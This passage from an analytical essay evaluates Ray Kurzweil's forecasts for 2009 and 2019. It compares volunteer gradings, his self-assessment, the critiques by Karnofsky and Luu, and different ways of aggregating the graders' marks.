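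| Forecasts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess (calculated) | – | 21% |
| Technology | 47 of 128 | 37% |
| Ten years ahead, all subjects | 16 of 47 | 34% |
| Kahn and Wiener's book *The Year 2000* (1967) | 12 of 32 | 37.5% |
| Based on quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Based on expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% |

Kurzweil's 43% looks good beside most of these, but the scoring rules are too different for a direct comparison. Mullins counted an event that came too early as a failure, whereas a technology that arrived in 2003 could still make Kurzweil's description of 2009 true. Mullins also left out more than 300 forecasts that the researchers couldn't verify. And the 43% includes "weakly true" marks; without them, Kurzweil's score is 27.5%. At most, the comparison suggests that he did respectably for someone looking ten years ahead, but it doesn't show what score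 his chapter would have got by chance.

### Why Kurzweil's own score was twice as high

A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* listed five possible explanations for the gap between the panel's marks and the self-grading.

Kurzweil may have expressed himself unclearly, so that assessors sometimes marked a prediction he never meant to make. Most random predictions are false, so misunderstandings would tend to lower his score. But they would have to be extremely common to turn a real success rate of 86% into 43%. Assessors would have had to withhold "true" or "weakly true" from half of the statements that deserved it, without making any mistakes in his favour.

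The same arithmetic applies to the suggestion that assessors didn't know about the latest technology. This surely happened sometimes, as it had with satt and the walking machines. The commenter thought it was the strongest criticism Kurzweil could make of the method, and proposed showing assessors his arguments to see how many changed their minds. That would have been a good test. But someone who has never heard of a product is most likely to be wrong about whether it exists, and many of the predictions are about what most people do.

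Kurzweil may also have been wrong about how widely technologies had spread. He predicted that virtual environments with "full visual realism" would replace the online chat rooms of the 1990s by 2009, and he marks this prediction correct. As part of his evidence, he cites Cisco's sale of over two thousand virtual meeting rooms. He also says that he gives about twenty speeches a year through a system that makes him appear on a distant stage, and that he is the only speaker in the world with one in a personal office. These examples are very little evidence of how ordinary people chatted online in 2009.

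Vague wording gives a grader room to be charitable, and Kurzweil was likely to be more charitable to himself than volunteers from LessWrong would be. But charity doesn't explain some of his grades. He marks as correct a prediction that government authorities have the keys to encrypted communications. One of his examples is India's dispute with the maker of the BlackBerry phone, but the Indian government was demanding the keys because it couldn't read the messages, which is evidence against the prediction. His evidence about American surveillance is more relevant.

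The commenter's remaining explanation is that Kurzweil and the assessors used different scales. They may have divided the text differently or disagreed about how exact a prediction had to be. For example, "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Another reader thought Kurzweil used "typical" for things that are merely unsurprising and "common" for things that are on sale, whatever their price or popularity. Kurzweil's grade for home servers fits this loose reading. He had predicted that most users would have servers in their homes and offices, and he marked this correct by counting ordinary computers, digital video recorders and Apple TV boxes as servers.

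Charitable grading and loose scales probably explain most of the gap, and Kurzweil's optimism about how widely people used new products explains some of it. The totals aren't enough to separate these causes, since each would raise his score. The assessors' written comments might have helped, and one reader asked for them to compare with Kurzweil's analysis. Armstrong was reluctant to release them because many were very informal and the assessors hadn't written them for that purpose.

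Another reader blamed "defensive pessimism", the habit of expecting little to avoid disappointment. That might explain gloomy forecasts, but the assessors were judging what had already happened.

### Armstrong's case for trusting the model over the man

In January 2013 Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". In a paper submitted ten weeks later, he and his colleagues called the same result impressive, because the predictions were often specific and sometimes failed for that reason. They thought the marks validated Kurzweil's main model, the continuing exponential growth of computing, and showed that he had some ability to project its effects. But they took his self-grading to imply that he didn't use feedback well, so they recommended paying more attention to his model than to his subjective judgement.

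The model they mean is narrower than the law of accelerating returns in Kurzweil's book, which also covers the evolution of life. They tested the broad law by imagining that history had gone slightly differently, a method they call a counterfactual resiliency check. For example, the ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a second and worse Black Death might have brought down the European nations before the Renaissance. If such things could have happened, it is hard to believe that a law fixed the pace of technology. But they could think of few plausible histories in which technological civilisation survived the last fifty years without computing growing exponentially. They therefore reject the broad law but keep the narrower one about computing.

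This is reasonable, but it doesn't depend on the panel. Most of the marks bear only indirectly on the curves. If a false mark for dictation doesn't refute exponential growth, a true mark for China doesn't confirm it. To show that the marks favour the model, Armstrong and his co-authors would have needed to separate the statements that follow closely from the curves and find that these did better than the rest, but they didn't make this comparison. A reader who commented in 2020 had the impression that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. If that is right, it counts somewhat against their reading, although a forecaster can be wrong about what chips are made of and still right about how fast they run.

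Mullins's study offers some support for trusting models over experts. In it, forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded three times as often as those based on expert opinion. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the difference may reflect that report as much as expert judgement.

Kurzweil's poor self-grading also may not mean that he uses feedback poorly. He was defending himself against critics, and people in that position don't always admit what they have learned. He did keep the grade "correct" for three-dimensional chips after narrowing the claim, which counts against him. But his self-grading mainly shows that we shouldn't rely on his own account of his record. The panel's 43% is more direct evidence of his judgement about the future, because he had to use that judgement to get from exponential curves to most of the statements in the chapter.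 If 43% is impressive, some of the credit belongs to the judgement that Armstrong and his co-authors advise us to discount.

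## Later gradings and the dispute over how to add up the marks

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also has a chapter on 2019, and in spring 2020 Armstrong had volunteers grade it. He divided the chapter into 105 statements. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 returned their marks, and 24 of those marked every statement. That gave him 3,078 marks, nearly six times as many as the panel had produced for 2009.

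Kurzweil did much worse on his predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists 12% of the marks as true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. True and weakly true marks came to 24%, compared with 43% (228 of the panel's 531 marks) for the 2009 chapter. One LessWrong reader, who knew the earlier result and expected a worse one, wrote down a guess of 15–20% true and 35–45% false before looking, which was still too optimistic.

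### What changed between the two gradings

In *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* (2020), Armstrong kept the five-point scale and the random order but changed the instructions. He asked assessors to ignore the effects of COVID-19. He also dropped the grace period, which would lower Kurzweil’s score because a statement had to be true in 2019 itself. The 2009 panel had to refuse Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt, but Armstrong told the new assessors to go by their intuitive reading of ambiguous words, which would probably raise the score.

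Neither seems large enough to explain a fall of 19 points. The missing grace period would explain the fall only if about 20 of the 105 statements had come true in 2020 or 2021. A reader pointed out two that came true in 2020, when most meetings and most contact between teachers and students were remote because of the pandemic. The longer horizon is a simpler explanation, since a small mistake about the speed of change has twice as long to grow.

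Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality also lowered his score. The assessors were unanimous on only five statements. They marked all five false, and all five were about virtual reality or people appearing by projection. One said that an artificial environment for touch was widely available and fully convincing. Another said that people often preferred virtual sex even when their partner was nearby. The five mistakes were hardly independent, because they all depended on the same technology becoming good and popular.

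The statement with the best average mark, 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The next best, at 1.4, was that people would use near-unbreakable encryption but privacy would remain a major political issue, with almost everyone's movements stored in a database somewhere. Armstrong thought the second prediction was far from trivial to make in 1999, and it looks like one of Kurzweil's better ones.

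### Karnofsky's "fine" and Luu's 7%

In June 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used the two gradings in an argument about futurists in general. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity, and in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* he responded to the objection that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future.

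Karnofsky's verdict of "fine" rests mainly on the records of three science fiction writers. He had a group called Arb Research collect predictions from their non-fiction about events at least 30 years ahead. With ambiguous cases left out, Isaac Asimov got 44% right, Arthur C. Clarke 47% and Robert Heinlein 32%. Karnofsky discusses Kurzweil only in an appendix, where he rates him between "mediocre" and "fine", judging him too aggressive but crediting him with some notable hits.

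If we leave out the undecided marks in the same way, Kurzweil's figures are 48% for 2009 and 26% for 2019. The comparison is a little unfair to him because he gave particular years for his predictions, while most of the writers' predictions had no clear date and Arb filled in an average horizon for them.

Later in 2022 the programmer Dan Luu published a much harsher assessment. To find forecasting methods that work, he graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He gave Kurzweil 4 out of 59 (7%), or 7 out of 62 (11%) if a few more items he thought arguable are included.

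Luu was responding to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who had cited the 86% figure alongside a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) also quotes the figure, but warns that some independent estimates are much lower. Kurzweil's 86% is for 147 predictions, all about 2009, while Luu's 7% is for the Wikipedia list, which paraphrases predictions for dates from 1985 to 2019 and has only fifteen under 2009. So 7% is a fair answer to Diamandis, who had presented 86% as Kurzweil's record since the 1990s, but it can't replace the panel's result for the 2009 chapter.

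Luu also marks strictly. Much as satt had done with Armstrong's ten paragraphs, he rejects the prediction of personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books because only the book-sized ones existed. He is more persuasive on displays in eyeglasses. He points out that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so a few specialised users in 2009 can't make the prediction a success. This answers Kurzweil's literal defence well, because on such a loose reading the prediction was already largely true in 1999.

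He gives no extra credit for boldness either, because the predictions Kurzweil got right tended to be dull. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that the world economy would not collapse, and that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019, which only required their slow growth to continue.

### Marks and predictions

Luu's more important criticism is that adding up everyone's marks produces a "nonsensical number" that is of very little use for working out how many predictions came true. Karnofsky wrote that 52% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were flatly false, and Slashdot reported that the assessors had classed 12% of them as true, but both figures are shares of the marks the assessors gave.

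A small example shows the problem. Suppose three assessors mark two statements, using 1 for true and 5 for false:

| | Assessor A | Assessor B | Assessor C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Second statement | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.7 |

Three of the six marks are "true", so the pooled share is 50%. By majority vote, one of the two statements counts as true, which is also 50%. If we require unanimity, neither statement counts as true. If the second statement's marks were 5, 5, 5, the pooled share would fall to 33%, but the share true by majority would stay at 50%.

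Luu adds that many assessors skipped statements, so some statements count for more than others. This is a smaller problem than he suggests, because the 24 people who marked everything supplied 2,520 of the 3,078 marks (82%), and their marks give every statement equal weight. Armstrong also tried excluding the four assessors who had left gaps instead of working down the list, and the results were the same to two significant figures. The difference between marks and predictions also appears in the example above, which has no gaps.

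To count predictions, we have to turn each statement's marks into a single verdict. A reply to Luu on LessWrong worked out several versions for the 2019 data:

| Rule for calling a statement true | Statements out of 105 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mean mark under 1.5 | 3 | 3% |
| Median mark of 1 | 6 | 6% |
| Mean mark under 2 | 8 | 8% |
| "True" is the commonest mark | 14 | 13% |

Luu uses the first rule, which amounts to rounding the mean to the nearest mark. The objection in the reply was that a cutoff of 1.5 gives too much weight to outlying assessors, who may have read the statement differently or got the facts wrong. This seems right. Each statement received about 29 marks on average. If 25 assessors mark a statement true and 4 mark it false, the mean is 1.55 and the statement fails, even though 86% of the assessors marked it true.

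Averaging also pulls the false statements towards the middle. By Luu's count, 32 of the 105 statements had a mean of at least 4.5, which makes 30% of them false. Averaging therefore reduces the false share from 52% to 30% as well as the true share from 12% to 3%, so quoting only the 3% would be misleading. The other two thirds of the statements end up in between, often because the assessors disagreed.

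Taking the most common mark has the opposite weakness, since a statement can pass with far less than a majority. For a statement about cochlear implants, the most common mark was "true", but the mean was about 2.5 because many assessors gave it a 4 or a 5. The reply's author attributed this to the wording, because people could reasonably disagree about what "very effective" and "widely used" meant. After looking through the 14 statements that passed this test, the same author thought eight were true, perhaps five or six of those non-trivially.

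The median is probably the best of these rules, because it requires about half the assessors to say "true" and ignores how strongly the others disagree. But the table's figures aren't comparable with the 24% for 2019, which includes weakly true marks. Luu thinks that a statement read as written is either true or false, and that "weakly true" is therefore a form of false. The reply argued that if an unlikely event predicted for 2010 happens in 2011, the prediction is technically wrong, but that this is a very different kind of mistake from predicting something for 1965 that still hasn't happened.

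Luu also distrusts the assessors, because he often sees obviously wrong comments rise to the top of forums such as LessWrong. That is weak evidence about these particular volunteers. Armstrong thanked nearly half of them by name, so readers can look up what those volunteers have written elsewhere. A stronger objection is that Armstrong had no procedure for catching factual mistakes. Arb Research, by contrast, offered readers $5 for each entry in its data that it corrected because of their feedback.

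### The same criticism of the 2009 marks

Luu is right that each statement in the 2009 chapter received few marks, but wrong about how the panel produced them. He says the assessors picked predictions arbitrarily, but each had a separate random list and followed it almost exactly. He also says Armstrong marked every prediction, whereas *Assessing Kurzweil* credits Olivia Schaefer with that.

The lists kept assessors from choosing easy statements, so the 43% is a reasonable estimate of how often these nine people, weighted by how many statements each marked, would call one of the 172 statements true or weakly true. It doesn't measure how many of the statements were true.

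To see how far apart the two figures could be, suppose every statement had exactly three marks, which is close to the average, and two of them decide the verdict. If the favourable marks fell mostly in pairs, up to 64% of the statements could be true by majority. If they fell in threes, with the rest spread one to a statement, the figure could be as low as 14%. The actual number of marks varied between statements, which would shift these limits somewhat. But even the upper limit is well below Kurzweil's 86%, so pooling doesn't create the gap between his figure and the panel's.

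The Youtopia figure is more open to bias, because those volunteers chose which statements to grade. *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* gives a total that double-counts the 33 statements they picked for a second opinion. For the 2019 data, Luu would rather use Armstrong's marks alone than pool everyone's, but the earlier disagreement between Armstrong and satt had shown how much the result depends on who does the grading.

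### Predictions that came true late

Some of Kurzweil's misses were on their way. Luu dates usable dictation on a computer to about 2013, when deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had made it accurate enough for people willing to make major corrections. His notes also follow up several predictions that were due by about 2010, most of which resemble ones in the 2009 chapter:

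| Prediction | Around 2010 | In 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones translate speech | Hopeless | Poor, but some help to a tourist |
| Machines read to blind people and help them navigate | No | Partly, and improving |
| Answering machines question callers and screen calls | No | Arguably |
| Robotic legs let paraplegics walk | Perhaps a prototype | Still hardly in use |
| Cables are disappearing | No | Not close |

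Kurzweil did best here on speech and vision, and the verdict on translation predates the current generation of language models. Dictation is a more awkward case, because people may still prefer to type even if software can transcribe speech perfectly. *Futurism's Track Record* finds this pattern in past forecasts generally, with futurists far better at judging what will become feasible than when, and showing little ability to predict the social consequences.

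Some people have claimed that Kurzweil's 2009 predictions were mostly true by 2019. Armstrong mentioned this claim in 2020, but linked to a forum thread as support. When a reader asked whether anyone had established it, nobody produced a systematic grading. Luu's notes don't support the claim that the predictions were mostly true, although he is a strict judge.

Lateness counts fully against a dated forecast but less against the trend behind it, because Kurzweil could be right about the trend and wrong about how much computing power a task needs. If computing power per dollar doubles every *d* years, a task that needs *K* times as much becomes affordable after *d* × log₂ *K* years. Suppose Kurzweil expects a task to need 32 times as much, with a doubling every two years. That takes five doublings, so he predicts it will happen in ten years. If the task really needs 1,024 times as much, it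 takes ten doublings and arrives ten years late, even though he was right about the trend. It also arrives ten years late if he was right about the task but wrong about the trend, and the doubling time is four years.

Either mistake would make a ten-year forecast ten years late, but they would delay a twenty-year forecast by different amounts. Underestimating what a task needs by the same factor of 32 would again make the forecast ten years late, while a doubling time twice as long as Kurzweil assumed would make it twenty years late. So if he misjudged the tasks, his 2019 predictions should mostly be true in 2029, and if he misjudged the speed, in 2039. Armstrong suggested regrading them at both dates. One reader gave the first possibility a 15% chance and the second 25%, and Armstrong expected no consistent pattern.

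The trend in computing also doesn't fully explain the late successes. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted them by extrapolating from the statistical methods then used for speech and translation. The improvement Luu describes came from neural networks, and Kurzweil had predicted growing interest in those by 2009. Luu marks that prediction false because interest took off only in 2012 and Kurzweil had put genetic algorithms in the same sentence. The prediction was wrong about the date, but only by three years, and Kurzweil had picked out a technology that turned out to matter a great deal.

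Most inventions stay in existence, so almost any forecaster's score will rise if we wait long enough, and regrading has to allow for this. But not every late prediction gets closer to coming true. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he expected this by 2029. The date had moved back 18 years in the space of 15, so by Kurzweil's own estimate the prediction was further from coming true than when he made it.
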